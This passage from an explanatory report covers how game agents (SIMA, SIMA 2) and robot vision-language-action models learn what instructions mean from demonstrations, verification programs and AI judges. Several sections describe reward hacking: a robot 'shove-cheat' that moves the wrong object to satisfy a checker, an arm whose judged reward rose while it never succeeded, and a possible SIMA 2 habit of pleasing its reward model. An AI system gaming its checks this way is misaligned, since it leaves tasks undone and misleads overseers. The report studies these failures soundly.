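| SIMA, trained on all environments | about 165% |
| Trained on all environments except the tested one | about 90% |
| Trained on all environments, without language | just above 30% |

SIMA outperformed the specialists in every environment, by 67% on average. Gato's experiments had left it unclear whether training on one task improved performance on others. In SIMA it clearly did, probably because turning, walking and opening menus work in similar ways across 3D games. Recordings from Goat Simulator 3 can thus improve the agent's response to "turn left" in Valheim.

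More surprisingly, an agent that had never seen a game did nearly as well in it, on average, as an agent trained only on that game. The single-game agents are a modest baseline, though, and Marino notes that the transfer varied from one environment to another. The 2024 agent did worse in later tests on two other games. In ASKA, another Viking survival game, the SIMA Team found that it could generally do only the most basic tasks, such as opening the map or picking up an object right beside it. It also failed to recognize a campfire there, although it had seen campfires before, apparently because it had learned to recognize them by how they looked in its training games. In Minecraft, it completed two of 50 types of task, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders.

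The researchers also compared SIMA with people on a separate set of tasks in No Man's Sky. SIMA succeeded 34% of the time, and human players who had helped produce the training data succeeded 60% of the time. The human rate was this low partly because the judging was strict. Some players failed because they did something unnecessary first, such as opening the starship menu when the instruction was to recharge the mining beam. Part of the gap between 60% and 100% therefore reflects disagreement between players and judges about what an instruction requires, so SIMA's 34% is better compared with the human 60% than with a perfect score.

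### What the agent without language shows

The agent in the last row of the table learned from the same environments but never received an instruction in training or testing. Google DeepMind describes its behavior as "appropriate but aimless". It might gather resources, as players often do, when the task was to walk somewhere. Its behavior almost entirely follows the habit rule from the bowl example.

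The agent without language scored about a fifth as high as SIMA. On the No Man's Sky tasks it succeeded 11% of the time, about a third as often as SIMA. An agent that ignored its instructions could not have done much better than one that received none, so these tests mostly require language, and SIMA uses it. Guidance doesn't explain the difference. Marino reports that in three research environments, SIMA scored lower with guidance switched off but still far above the agent without language.

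The ablation is much less informative about individual words. An agent could do far better than one acting on habit alone by sorting instructions into rough groups, such as walking, gathering and opening menus, and then acting on the nearest suitable object. If raspberries were the only thing to gather, it could follow "pick the raspberries" by understanding only "gather something". Such an agent would be using language, but it would fail if mushrooms grew closer than the berries. The distractor tasks test for this weakness, and other tasks give the agent a new goal partway through to test whether it switches. Averages over all tasks mix these with tasks an agent can pass with only a rough understanding of the instruction.

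A counterfactual test would be more precise. An evaluator would load the same saved game twice, ask for the raspberries once and the mushrooms once, and count a success only if the agent got both right. The agent without language would score close to zero, and so would an agent that used instructions only to tell one kind of task from another. SIMA's lead over them would then measure grounding, whereas the published ablation measures grounding combined with that simpler ability.

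### The four questions for SIMA

SIMA receives a short instruction from the user and the scene from the game. It learned what instructions mean from people playing games, some of whom described their own recordings while others acted on requests from a setter. Its language encoder had no earlier knowledge of words that could have corrected mistakes in how these people used them.

Training does not involve checking whether the agent succeeds. In the evaluation, either a hand-written rule checks the game state or on-screen text for success, or a person judges it using the researchers' convention about irrelevant actions.

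The recordings don't show which true description of a clip the player was acting on, so they don't determine what counts as "food", for example, in a scene unlike the recorded ones. They also don't show how much of a player's incidental behavior is part of the task. The judges have a firm view on this, but the agent never trains on their verdicts.

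## SIMA 2: rewards return as a model that judges success

SIMA learned by copying people and was never trained on whether it had followed its instructions. Its successor, SIMA 2, which the SIMA Team presented in December 2025, also starts by learning from recordings of people, but then practices for rewards. In its training games, programs check whether it succeeded. In a game it has never seen, another AI model watches a video of each attempt and scores it. Nobody has to write a reward function for the new game, but the agent is again trained to get a high score, which can be wrong.

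### A language model learns to play

SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a fast Google model. It receives recent screen images, the instruction and a record of its own earlier output. It then writes text in a fixed format, which a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. The same output can also include remarks to the user and reasoning that the user doesn't see.

The first stage of training is behavior cloning. Most of the data is human gameplay, which the researchers collected much as they had for SIMA. They mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary training data so that the model could still converse and reason.

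People don't write down their thoughts while playing a game, so the SIMA Team selected a fairly small number of good recordings and used the larger Gemini Pro to add reasoning and dialogue consistent with what the player could see and then did. The team calls the result bridge data. It shares a weakness with SIMA's hindsight labels, because a model given the next action can always produce a sensible reason for it, even if the player had a different one. Some examples also continue after the task is finished, while the player does nothing, which teaches the agent to stay still.

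The new base model lets SIMA 2 follow instructions that go far beyond the vocabulary of the annotated gameplay. When a user told it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it reasoned that this meant the red one and went there. It follows instructions in French and Mandarin, although all its gameplay data are in English, and it treats an ax emoji next to a tree emoji as a request to chop down a tree. Users can also draw on a screenshot to mark a place or object.

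However, understanding language is not enough to play these games. The researchers tested unmodified Gemini models on the automatically checked tasks from the training environments, using carefully refined prompts. Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2% of the time and Pro 7.0%. Both models presumably knew what a campfire is but could not reliably make a character walk to one. Gameplay training taught Gemini to connect words with actions, but it weakened some of its other abilities. After training, SIMA 2 scored 8% lower than the original model on a coding test, 15% lower on competition mathematics and about 20% lower on difficult science questions, in relative terms.

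### Rewards from a program

Reinforcement learning comes next. Each practice task is a triple (s₀, ℓ, v), consisting of a saved starting state, an instruction and a verification function, which is a program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. In its simplest form, the objective is

maximize over π: E[ v(τ) ]

where τ is the attempt that policy π makes from s₀ after receiving ℓ, v(τ) is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and E averages over the triples and attempts. In behavior cloning, no term of the loss depended on whether the drawer opened. Here, nothing else counts. Some tasks have additional shaped rewards, like the Lego arm's rewards for intermediate steps, which the researchers added to make the agent follow instructions better and be easier to control. The SIMA Team doesn't list them.

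Most of the triples came from people. Contractors started in a random game state, explored, and suggested tasks. The researchers then ran the verification functions over all the human recordings, found moments when a player had completed a goal, and paired each one with a nearby game state. They dropped tasks that a person couldn't finish in the time allowed. Another set of tasks pairs screenshots with questions, and the agent earns a reward for answering correctly.

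The agent therefore learns what an instruction means from the verification function as well as from the recordings. The recordings show what people did after hearing "pick the raspberries", and the verification function determines which outcomes earn a reward. A rule that only checks for the word "raspberries" on the screen could at worst let SIMA pass a test by luck, but as a training reward it makes the agent more likely to blunder into the bush again. Tasks whose outcome no program can detect get no reward at this stage, so the agent's interpretation of "a welcoming shelter" still comes from imitation and from Gemini's earlier training.

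### Tests that require the agent to stop

The SIMA Team also tightened many of its evaluation tests. Under the old rules, an agent passed as soon as the right text appeared on the screen. An agent told to open the map could therefore have passed by opening every menu until it reached the map.

For tasks where it makes sense, the text must now stay visible for several seconds. In some tasks, the agent also fails if it takes too many actions after finishing. The researchers also added many more sequences, in which each instruction arrives only when the previous task is complete, and the whole sequence fails if any task does. If the steps were independent, an agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time would complete a sequence of four only 41% of the time.

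The SIMA Team argues that requiring persistence selects for more intentional behavior, because an agent that pauses has apparently recognized that it is done. The new rules exclude an agent that flips through menus. They are weaker evidence that the agent recognizes it is done, because the bridge data train SIMA 2 to stand still at the end of a task, and it may have learned when people usually stop. Whether it recognizes success or has learned when to stop hardly matters to a user who wants to give another instruction. The stricter tests also resolve an ambiguity in the instruction "open the map" by requiring the agent to leave the map open.

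### How much better it plays

On these harder tests, SIMA 2 succeeds about twice as often as SIMA in the training environments and comes close to experienced human players. The ratio is similar whether programs or people judge the attempts. For the tasks that people judge, five raters watch each video independently, because raters don't always agree. SIMA 2 nearly matches people at interacting with things and handling objects but clearly trails them in combat and gathering resources. Some of the human failures are poor measures of skill, since a few tasks allow only three seconds and players lost time to inattention or a slow connection.

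SIMA 2 beat SIMA by more than 10 percentage points in two games absent from training, the Viking survival game ASKA and Minecraft, where the tasks came from MineDojo. It completed 26 of the 50 types of Minecraft task, while SIMA completed two. People who had played other video games but not these succeeded at their first attempt on about 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks and 19% of the Minecraft tasks. The SIMA Team warns against reading much into the comparison between people and agents, because people failed mostly by running out of time and the agents failed by exploring badly.

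SIMA 2 differs from SIMA in its base model, its data and its use of rewards, so the doubling doesn't show how much the rewards contributed. The wider vocabulary clearly comes from Gemini. In NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, an associate professor at the university, says the result is interesting and calls playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode".

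### Gemini sets the tasks and scores the attempts

Verification functions take work to write, and each one covers only a particular kind of outcome. To let SIMA 2 improve in a new game without them, the researchers built a loop:

1. A Gemini model, the task setter, looks at the current state of the game and proposes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model, the reward model, watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100.
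4. The researchers train SIMA 2 on its scored attempts, and the improved agent goes back to step 1.

The reward model scores attempts using a written rubric that covers, among other things, whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. The researchers adjusted the rubric until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos, where people had compared two attempts and picked the better one. A score of 50 or more counts as success. These comparisons can show which attempt should score higher, but not what score should count as success. If one failed attempt came closer than another, a reward model that scores them 70 and 55 agrees with the human preference but still counts both as successes.

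The researchers first tried the loop in ASKA without a task setter, using a fixed list of instructions such as "Gather the berries" and "Extinguish the campfire". SIMA 2 initially scored at least 50 on less than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds it did so on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for hours.

With the task setter added, training focused on skills that help a player advance and skills on which the agent scored poorly. For example, the agent learned to use ASKA's crafting menu, which differs from the menus in the training games. When the researchers then gave it instructions by hand, it got much further in the game than it had before practicing and built a shelter within an hour.

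SIMA 2 also went through the loop in Genie 3, a model that generates an interactive 3D world from a description or picture. The agent practiced in city scenes, where its scores often rose by 25 points or more, and then scored higher on most tasks in natural landscapes it had never practiced in.

### When the same judge trains and measures

The ASKA scores before and after practice come from the same reward model that the agent trained on, so that model's errors can distort both the training and the scores. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts. The reward model approves 18 of the successes but also 8 of the 80 failures, perhaps because the agent ended up standing beside the right object. Failures then make up 31% of the 26 approved attempts.

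A judge tends to make the same mistake in similar situations, so those eight failures are likely to share a pattern the agent can learn, rather than only adding noise to training. The agent can learn to walk up to objects and stand there, which is easier than using them and still raises its score. In the extreme case, the judge marks every attempt as a success while the agent never succeeds, and the agent's scores are the same as if it had mastered every task.

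The gains in natural landscapes show that SIMA 2 didn't merely memorize the city scenes. It could still have learned which behaviors the reward model scores highly, since the same model scores both settings and a habit of standing beside things would carry over to a forest. A better world generator wouldn't solve this problem. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduces a successor with sound and more advanced physics, which could offer richer practice, but someone or something would still have to score it.

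The shelter is much better evidence, because ASKA's own rules determine whether a player has the materials and can build one. A policy that had only learned to get high scores from the reward model would be unlikely to build a shelter. So the practice did teach SIMA 2 to play ASKA better. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the shelter is a single demonstration in which a person chose the instructions, and the scores on the fixed tasks come from the reward model.

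The comparison with experienced players is hard to interpret for the same reason. The rubric penalizes unnecessary actions, and human players had already lost points for these in SIMA's evaluation. SIMA 2 may have scored higher than people in ASKA because it learned to avoid unnecessary actions, because it learned what the judge scores highly, or both. The SIMA Team reports no ratings by people for the self-improved agent. Having the usual five raters watch videos from before and after practice would be a fairly easy way to separate these explanations.

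The SIMA Team reports that SIMA 2 struggles with long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and checking whether a goal has been reached, and that it has a short memory, imprecise control and an imperfect understanding of complex 3D scenes. In a brief safety discussion, the researchers single out self-improvement as a reason for care, say they worked with an internal responsibility team, and describe the release as a limited preview for a small group of academics and game developers. They don't discuss the risk that an agent could learn to exploit its reward model.

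### A can pushed to its goal

Experiments with robot policies show what a simpler reward can do. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, started with OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA trained on demonstrations, and let it practice in simulation. An attempt earned 1 if the simulator's checker found the task complete and 0 otherwise. Their training method, a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the policy attempt the same task several times and compares the results:

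A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

R_i is the reward for attempt i, and the advantage A_i determines whether training makes the actions in that attempt more or less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the rewards are equal and the method discards the group.

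Practice raised success on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, from 48.9% to 96.9% for a policy that had seen one demonstration per task. A policy that had learned from 50 demonstrations per task without practice reached 91.0%. On four tasks with real robot arms, practice in simulation alone raised success from 17.5% to 38.5%. Policies still needed demonstrations to get started. A policy with no demonstrations of the harder two-armed tasks never succeeded, so it earned no reward and learned nothing.

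In Move Can Pot, one of those two-armed tasks, the robot must move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the arm grasps the can, carries it over and puts it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy sometimes pushed the can across the table instead. Li and colleagues call this "pushcut", short for "push-driven shortcut", and welcome it as evidence that reinforcement learning can discover strategies missing from the demonstrations. The reward made this possible because it is 1 whether the robot pushes or carries the can to the pot.

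Whether pushing violates the instruction depends partly on the wording. Li and colleagues describe the objective as moving the can beside the pot, which pushing achieves. *Prism-GRPO* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same task but describes the instruction as requiring the arm to lift the can. The benchmark varies the wording of its instructions, so pushing may satisfy some versions and violate others. The checker gives the same reward either way because it tests only where the objects end up.

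Even when the instruction's wording allows pushing, a user might object, because an open can of soup could spill and a rough can could scratch the table. In the demonstrations, people carry cans, a convention that nobody put into words. A policy trained only by behavior cloning keeps to this convention because it copies everything, but reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward gives the policy no reason to keep it. Pushing is an improvement for a closed can on a sturdy table, and many users would be happy with a faster robot. Neither the instruction nor the reward specifies which case the robot is in.

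Deng and colleagues found a behavior that is much harder to defend, the "shove-cheat", in which the arm pushes the pot toward the can and leaves the can where it was. The checker reports success because the can ends up beside the pot, although the robot has moved the wrong object. They counted a success as a shove-cheat if the pot moved at least 10 cm. Across five training runs with an ordinary pass-or-fail reward, between 0.7% and 7.0% of attempts were shove-cheats. With RL-ZVP, a method that also learns from groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail, the share reached 20.0% in one run.

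The cheat seems to have begun as a mistake. When the can is on the left, the robot should use its left arm, but the policy sometimes repeated the right-arm movement it had learned by imitation and hit the pot in between. The simulator let the pot slide unrealistically far, and the checker rewarded the collision, so the mistake became a strategy. On a real robot, the same blow moved the pot much less. In 25 real trials, RL-ZVP cheated by shoving the pot five times and succeeded cleanly only twice.

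The remedy in *Prism-GRPO* is to grade how the robot carried out the task:

R(τ) = success(τ) + λ q(τ)

Here q is a quality score between 0 and 1, and λ is 0.2. In the main experiments, q is lower the harder the robot hits objects other than its target. A clean success with q = 0.9 gets a reward of 1.18, a violent one with q = 0.1 gets 1.02, and a failure gets at most 0.2. In simulation, shove-cheats fell to between 0.6% and 1.3% of attempts. In 25 real trials, there were six clean successes and no shove-cheats. The ordinary reward had produced four clean successes and one shove-cheat on the real robot, so the real-robot counts are too small to show much on their own.

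This score discourages the agent from cheating by shoving the pot, because the pot isn't the target object. It wouldn't penalize a gentle push of the can, even if the instruction said to lift it. The engineers have added one condition that the instruction left out, and they would have to add others to cover spilled soup or a scratched table.

### How often vision-language judges are wrong

A model that reads the instruction and watches the video could in principle notice that the robot moved the pot instead of the can. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 22 vision-language models judge whether a robot has followed its instruction. The models watched 2,831 robot episodes and scored progress on the instruction from 1 (none) to 5 (perfect). GPT-5's scores differed from the human-verified ones by 0.81 points on average, Gemini 3 Pro's by 0.85, and those of Gemini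 Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, by 0.91. The errors varied widely across datasets. Gemini 3 Pro was off by 0.37 points on one and by 1.49 on another. Stronger models released since then may well do better.

Lee and colleagues also trained their own judge, RoboReward 8B, which had the lowest error, 0.67. They needed examples of failure, but most robot datasets contain only successes, so they paired successful videos with different instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a failure if the instruction is "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut successful videos short so that the task was unfinished. Without these added examples, the error of a smaller version of the judge rose from 0.85 to 1.45. Evidently a judge, like a policy, can ignore the instruction, and the same kind of data helps to correct both.

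They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, using rewards from different sources. The table shows the arm's success rate in 20 trials of each task.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The two models' average errors differ by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but the robots they trained performed very differently. On the monkey task, practice with the less accurate judge barely improved the robot.

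An agent's score can also rise with practice even when it never completes the task. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, using only a vision-language model's judgments as rewards. Over five runs, the arm's reward rose while its true success rate stayed at zero. The model often classified attempts as successful too early, for example when the arm had only picked the object up. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) describes a similar failure in models that generate videos of robots at work. After training on general-purpose video scores, these models produced some videos that scored highly without showing the task completed.

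The replies mostly make the judges stricter. *VLAW* (2026) found that a model answering yes or no judged too many failed attempts successful, so it counts an attempt as successful only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This greatly reduced false successes on 40 human-labeled attempts. *Reward as An Agent* uses gates so that a realistic-looking video can't make up for a failed task.

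Gumbsch and colleagues instead rewrite the judge's instructions. They take 3 to 10 demonstrations, with labels showing when the task is complete, and have a second model propose new wordings of the task until the judge's verdicts match the labels. They rate each wording by

O = TNR + 0.01 × TPR

where TNR is the share of unfinished moments that the judge correctly rejects and TPR is the share of finished ones that it correctly accepts. The small weight reflects how damaging false successes are. It also creates a loophole of its own. A judge that rejects everything scores 1.00, while a useful judge that accepts every success and wrongly accepts 2% of unfinished moments scores 0.99. The search can therefore get stuck on a wording that always produces "no", so the researchers run it several times from different starting points and keep the best result. Their method improved learning in several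 simulated tasks and on a real robot, but it requires demonstrations of each new task, which brings back some of the work that instructions were supposed to remove.

These results show that a plausible judge can completely mislead a learner, though they don't measure the judge in SIMA 2, which evaluates gameplay using a rubric that people helped calibrate. They also show that agreement with people on existing videos is a limited safeguard, because training produces new behavior and favors whatever the judge overrates.

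### The four questions for SIMA 2

The user gives SIMA 2 an instruction in ordinary language, and can add a sketch or a picture or continue the conversation. The agent got most of its understanding of the words from Gemini's earlier training, and learned to connect them to key presses from human gameplay. Verification functions then defined which outcomes counted as success in the training games, and a rubric defines this in new games.

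Programs judge success during the main stage of reinforcement learning, and programs and human raters judge it in the main evaluation. When the agent practices in a new game, a Gemini model judges success instead. In the ASKA and Genie 3 experiments, the same model also measured most of the improvement.

The instruction and a correct verdict on the outcome don't specify how the agent should reach that outcome, as the pushed can shows. The rubric partly addresses this by discouraging unnecessary actions, but someone had to decide that directness matters and how much. The published scores also don't show which of the judge's mistakes SIMA 2 has learned to repeat.

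## RT-2 and its successors: word meanings from the web, movements from robot data

SIMA 2 took its vocabulary from Gemini and its control of the keyboard from recordings of people playing. Engineers had already built robots the same way. In July 2023, Google DeepMind presented RT-2, a robot policy that began as a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on pictures and text to answer questions about images. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) called such policies vision-language-action models (VLAs). Later VLAs produce movements differently, but their makers share the hope that a robot can learn what words mean from the web and how to move from a much smaller set of robot recordings.

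### Movements written as text

A VLM outputs text, so Brohan and colleagues wrote the robot's movements as text. Each action has eight values: how far to move the hand along three axes, how far to turn it about three axes, how far to open the gripper, and whether to end the episode. They divided the range of each of the seven continuous values into 256 numbered bins, so one action becomes a string such as "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". In training, the model receives a camera image and a question asking what the robot should do to carry out the instruction, and it learns to answer with the action string.

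RT-2 has versions built on two VLMs, PaLI-X and PaLM-E, and neither needed new parts to represent robot actions as tokens. PaLI-X already had a token for every integer up to 1,000, but PaLM-E didn't, so the researchers reassigned its 256 least used tokens.

The robot recordings came from an earlier project, RT-1, in which 13 robots worked in an office kitchen over 17 months. Each recording has an instruction that names one of seven skills, such as picking something up or opening a drawer, and the objects involved. RT-2 learns to predict the next token of an action string, which is behavior cloning, as in Gato. But RT-2 starts from a trained VLM and keeps training on captions and questions about web pictures while it learns to control the robot. Brohan and colleagues call this co-fine-tuning. Robot data made up about half of the training mixture for PaLI-X and two-thirds for PaLM-E.

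### Twice RT-1's success in unfamiliar settings

The researchers ran about 6,000 trials, most of them on real robots in kitchens and offices. They compared RT-2 with RT-1, a 35-million-parameter network that learned from the same robot recordings but didn't start from a VLM. The table shows success rates in percent. In cells with two numbers, the first is for easier cases and the second for harder ones.

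| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 on PaLI-X (55 billion parameters) | RT-2 on PaLM-E (12 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| Unseen objects | 31 / 43 | 70 / 62 | 84 / 76 |
| Unseen backgrounds | 71 / 9 | 96 / 48 | 75 / 71 |
| Unseen environments | 26 / 14 | 63 / 35 | 36 / 33 |
| Average of the unseen cases | 32 | 62 | 62 |
| Instructions that need outside knowledge | 17 | 60 | 40 |

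There were more than 200 familiar tasks and more than 280 unseen ones. The last row covers 38 instructions about things missing from the robot data, such as "move coke can to taylor swift" and "pick up a sweet drink". Each model received every instruction five times, for a total of 190 trials per model. RT-1's 17% probably includes some successes by chance, since there are only a few places on a table to put a can.

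Starting from a VLM improved performance only on unfamiliar tasks. Size alone doesn't explain the improvement, although RT-2 is hundreds of times larger than RT-1. A version with 5 billion parameters averaged 9% success on unseen cases when trained from scratch and 42% when it started from the VLM's weights. Continuing to train on web data alongside robot data raised that version's average by two percentage points, helping with new objects but hurting with new backgrounds. It raised the average of the 55-billion-parameter version from 52% to 63%.

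### A new noun and a new kind of action

In the bowl example, the rule the network learned from the demonstrations depended partly on what it had learned before. A VLM can already find a bowl in a photograph, so the object rule is close to something it already does, and robot training is more likely to produce that rule.

Suppose a table holds a toy dinosaur, a toy horse and a toy lion, and someone asks the robot to pick up the extinct animal. An ideal policy would treat this as two problems:

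π(a | o, ℓ) = Σ_x p(x | o, ℓ) · p(a | o, x, k)

Here x ranges over the objects in view, and k is the kind of action the instruction asks for, such as picking up. The first factor is the probability that the words refer to object x, and the second is the probability of a movement that does k to x. If the VLM gives the dinosaur a probability of 0.98 and the arm has learned to pick up small toys, the robot will reach for the dinosaur almost every time, even though no demonstration mentioned extinction. The same applies to "the fruit". SIMA relied on its annotators to show how broadly a word like "food" applies, whereas a VLM is trained on many captions and articles that use such words.

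This is the best argument that pretraining makes instructions better determined, and RT-2's results support it. However, the formula describes an ideal, because RT-2 computes its numbers directly from the image and the sentence, and nothing in the network forces it to identify an object first.

An unfamiliar noun changes only the first factor, while an unfamiliar kind of action changes the second, which the web data can't supply. Brohan and colleagues state that web pretraining gave the robot no new motions, only new ways of using the ones in its recordings. RT-2 did poorly at wiping with a towel, using tools and folding, even though its VLM could presumably have described all three. In another test, a smaller version that had been trained to push only blocks went to the correct object, a pen, but the pen rolled when pushed and fell off the table.

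RT-2 also did poorly at grasping objects by a particular part, such as the handle. A VLM can probably identify a handle, but the instructions in the robot data named only whole objects, so the model had little basis for connecting the name of a part with a different grasp. Knowing what a word refers to helps only if the robot has learned some movement that depends on it. Similarly, for the instruction "move coke can near 3", the web data help the model find the 3, but the demonstrations determine how close the can must be to count as near.

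### A separate network for actions

The obvious way to teach robots more movements was to collect more recordings. Open X-Embodiment, a collaboration announced in late 2023, pooled more than a million recorded episodes from 22 kinds of robot. OpenVLA, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters released in 2024, was trained on this collection and still output its actions as tokens.

Tokens are slow to produce because the model must generate them one after another. If a robot needs 50 actions per second with eight values each, one second of movement takes 400 tokens. A compression method called FAST reduces this number considerably, but π0-FAST, a model that uses it, still needs about 750 milliseconds to compute one second of movement. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) puts the control rate of π0-FAST at 1.3 updates per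 second, compared with 10 for the 2024 model π0.

π0 is faster because it has a separate, smaller network for movements, called the action expert. The VLM, a 3-billion-parameter model called PaliGemma, processes the images and the instruction. The action expert reads the VLM's internal representations at every layer and produces a chunk of future actions as continuous numbers. In *FineART* (2026), which describes a robot model of the same design, the expert has 300 million parameters.

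The expert learns by flow matching, a method of turning random numbers into an action step by step. In training, the researchers take a recorded chunk of actions a, draw random noise ω of the same size, and mix them:

a_τ = τ a + (1 − τ) ω

The number τ lies between 0, where the mixture is pure noise, and 1, where it is the recorded action. The expert receives the mixture and has to predict the difference ω − a. Its loss is the squared error:

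L_flow = E[ ‖ ω − a − f(a_τ, o, ℓ) ‖² ]

where f is the expert's prediction. Suppose the recorded value for one joint is 0.6 and the noise is −0.4. Halfway, at τ = 0.5, the mixture is 0.1 and the correct prediction is −0.4 − 0.6 = −1.0. At run time there is no recorded action to mix in. The computer starts with fresh noise, subtracts a tenth of the expert's prediction, asks for a new prediction, and repeats. If the predictions are right, ten steps take −0.4 to 0.6.

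Different noise can lead to different actions, so the network can learn to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, as people do, instead of averaging the two and driving into it. But flow matching is still a form of behavior cloning. If some people in the recordings lift mugs by the handle and others by the rim, the instruction "pick up the mug" doesn't specify which grip to use, so the choice depends on the noise.

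### One model writes subtasks and another carries them out

Brohan and colleagues briefly trained a variant of RT-2 to generate a plan before each action. Given "I'm hungry", which names neither an object nor a movement, it output "pick rxbar chocolate" and then the eight numbers for the action. Physical Intelligence made this planning step a regular part of control in π0.5, which it presented in April 2025. The model first generates a subtask, such as picking up a plate, and then the movements for it.

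Google DeepMind divides robot control between two models. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) describes a high-level model that plans the task, estimates progress, searches Google for information, and calls a VLA to do the physical work. The VLA released alongside it, Gemini Robotics 1.5, alternates between written reasoning and actions, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

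A high-level policy π_high(s | o, ℓ) chooses a subtask s from the observation o and the instruction ℓ, and a low-level policy π_low(a | o, s) chooses the actions a to carry it out. Because the high-level model doesn't have to produce motor commands, its developers can preserve much of what it already knows. It could turn "the extinct animal" into "the green toy on the left", so the low-level policy would need to understand only common words. A person can also read the subtasks and correct a wrong one before the robot acts on it.

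The subtask doesn't include everything in the request, though. If a parent asks a robot to tidy the floor around a sleeping baby, "pick up the rattle" is a reasonable subtask, but it omits the reason to do it quietly. The high-level model also has to determine when a subtask is finished, and it may not do this reliably. Rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 barely improved the robot arm on the toy monkey task.

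The latest models can do much more with their hands than RT-2 could. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which controls whole humanoid bodies, along with a new planner, ER 2. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes the VLA tying knots and sealing a ziplock bag with a five-fingered hand. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced the next version in November. A Chinese press report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), gives some results from tests on more than 200 tasks. Success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% with the earlier baseline model to 93%, and success at sweeping litter into a dustpan with a brush rose from 0% to 52%. The baseline presumably recognized a lid and a brush, so most of this progress probably came from the second factor of the formula, the movements.

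### How robot training erodes what the model knew

The case for VLAs depends on the VLM's knowledge surviving robot training. That training changes the weights that store this knowledge, and a loss computed only on robot actions doesn't penalize forgetting anything the robot data don't use. The model can therefore lose much of what the VLM knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

*Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compares OpenVLA with Prismatic, the VLM it was built from, on tasks that require recognizing different kinds of things. OpenVLA did worse in nearly all categories, with the largest losses in traffic signs, arrows, public information symbols and weather symbols. Only color recognition was preserved, probably because robot instructions often depend on it. Pretraining was supposed to help with words that robot data never mention, as in "pick up the extinct animal," but this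 kind of knowledge was the most likely to be lost.

*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports an even steeper drop. Training another VLM, Qwen3-VL, on robot data alone reduced its score on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell which objects are in a picture, from 88.87% to 0.04%. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that guessed would score far higher than 0.04%. The score suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, though it may still have recognized the objects.

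In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) measured both abilities in the same models. The table's first column of numbers shows accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about ordinary photographs. The second shows the average success rate on three sets of simulated robot tasks from LIBERO.

| Model | Questions about photographs | Robot tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma, the original VLM | 53.8% | 0% |
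| π0-FAST | 9.9% | 80.0% |
| π0.5 | 8.2% | 91.3% |
| PaliGemma and π0-FAST, weights averaged equally | 21.7% | 0% |
| PaliGemma and π0.5, merged by component | 48.7% | 90.2% |

π0.5 answered fewer than one question in ten correctly but completed nine out of ten robot tasks. It must therefore retain some ability to connect its cameras to its movements, or at least to recognize which of the LIBERO tasks it faces. A loss of fluency doesn't prove that the robot will pick up the wrong thing. There is also evidence that apparent losses can be partly reversible. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) studies VLAs that learn one robot task after another, and finds that they retain some knowledge of earlier tasks that their performance no longer shows. That concerns knowledge of robot tasks, however, and not what a traffic sign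 means.

More direct evidence comes from a test in which Driess and colleagues told π0 to put a spoon in a bin and it grasped a piece of trash instead. They attribute this failure to the action expert, which starts training with random weights. Training adjusts each weight using a gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. In π0, the gradient of the flow-matching loss passes through the expert into the VLM. Early in training, the expert's errors mostly reflect its own random weights, so the VLM receives corrections that have little to do with the image or the instruction.

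### Ways to keep the knowledge

The simplest way to protect the VLM would be to freeze it and train only the expert. When Driess and colleagues tried this, the robot's performance fell to 0%. PaliGemma had not been trained on robot data, and its representations evidently lacked something the expert needed.

Their own method, knowledge insulation, lets the VLM learn about robots without learning from the expert. The VLM practices predicting actions as FAST tokens, along with captions and other web data. The expert learns the same actions by flow matching and reads the VLM's representations, but the researchers block the gradient at the point where the two networks meet:

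L = L_tokens + L_flow, with ∂L_flow / ∂θ_VLM = 0

θ_VLM stands for the VLM's weights. The tokens are needed only in training. At run time the expert produces the actions, so the robot keeps π0's speed.

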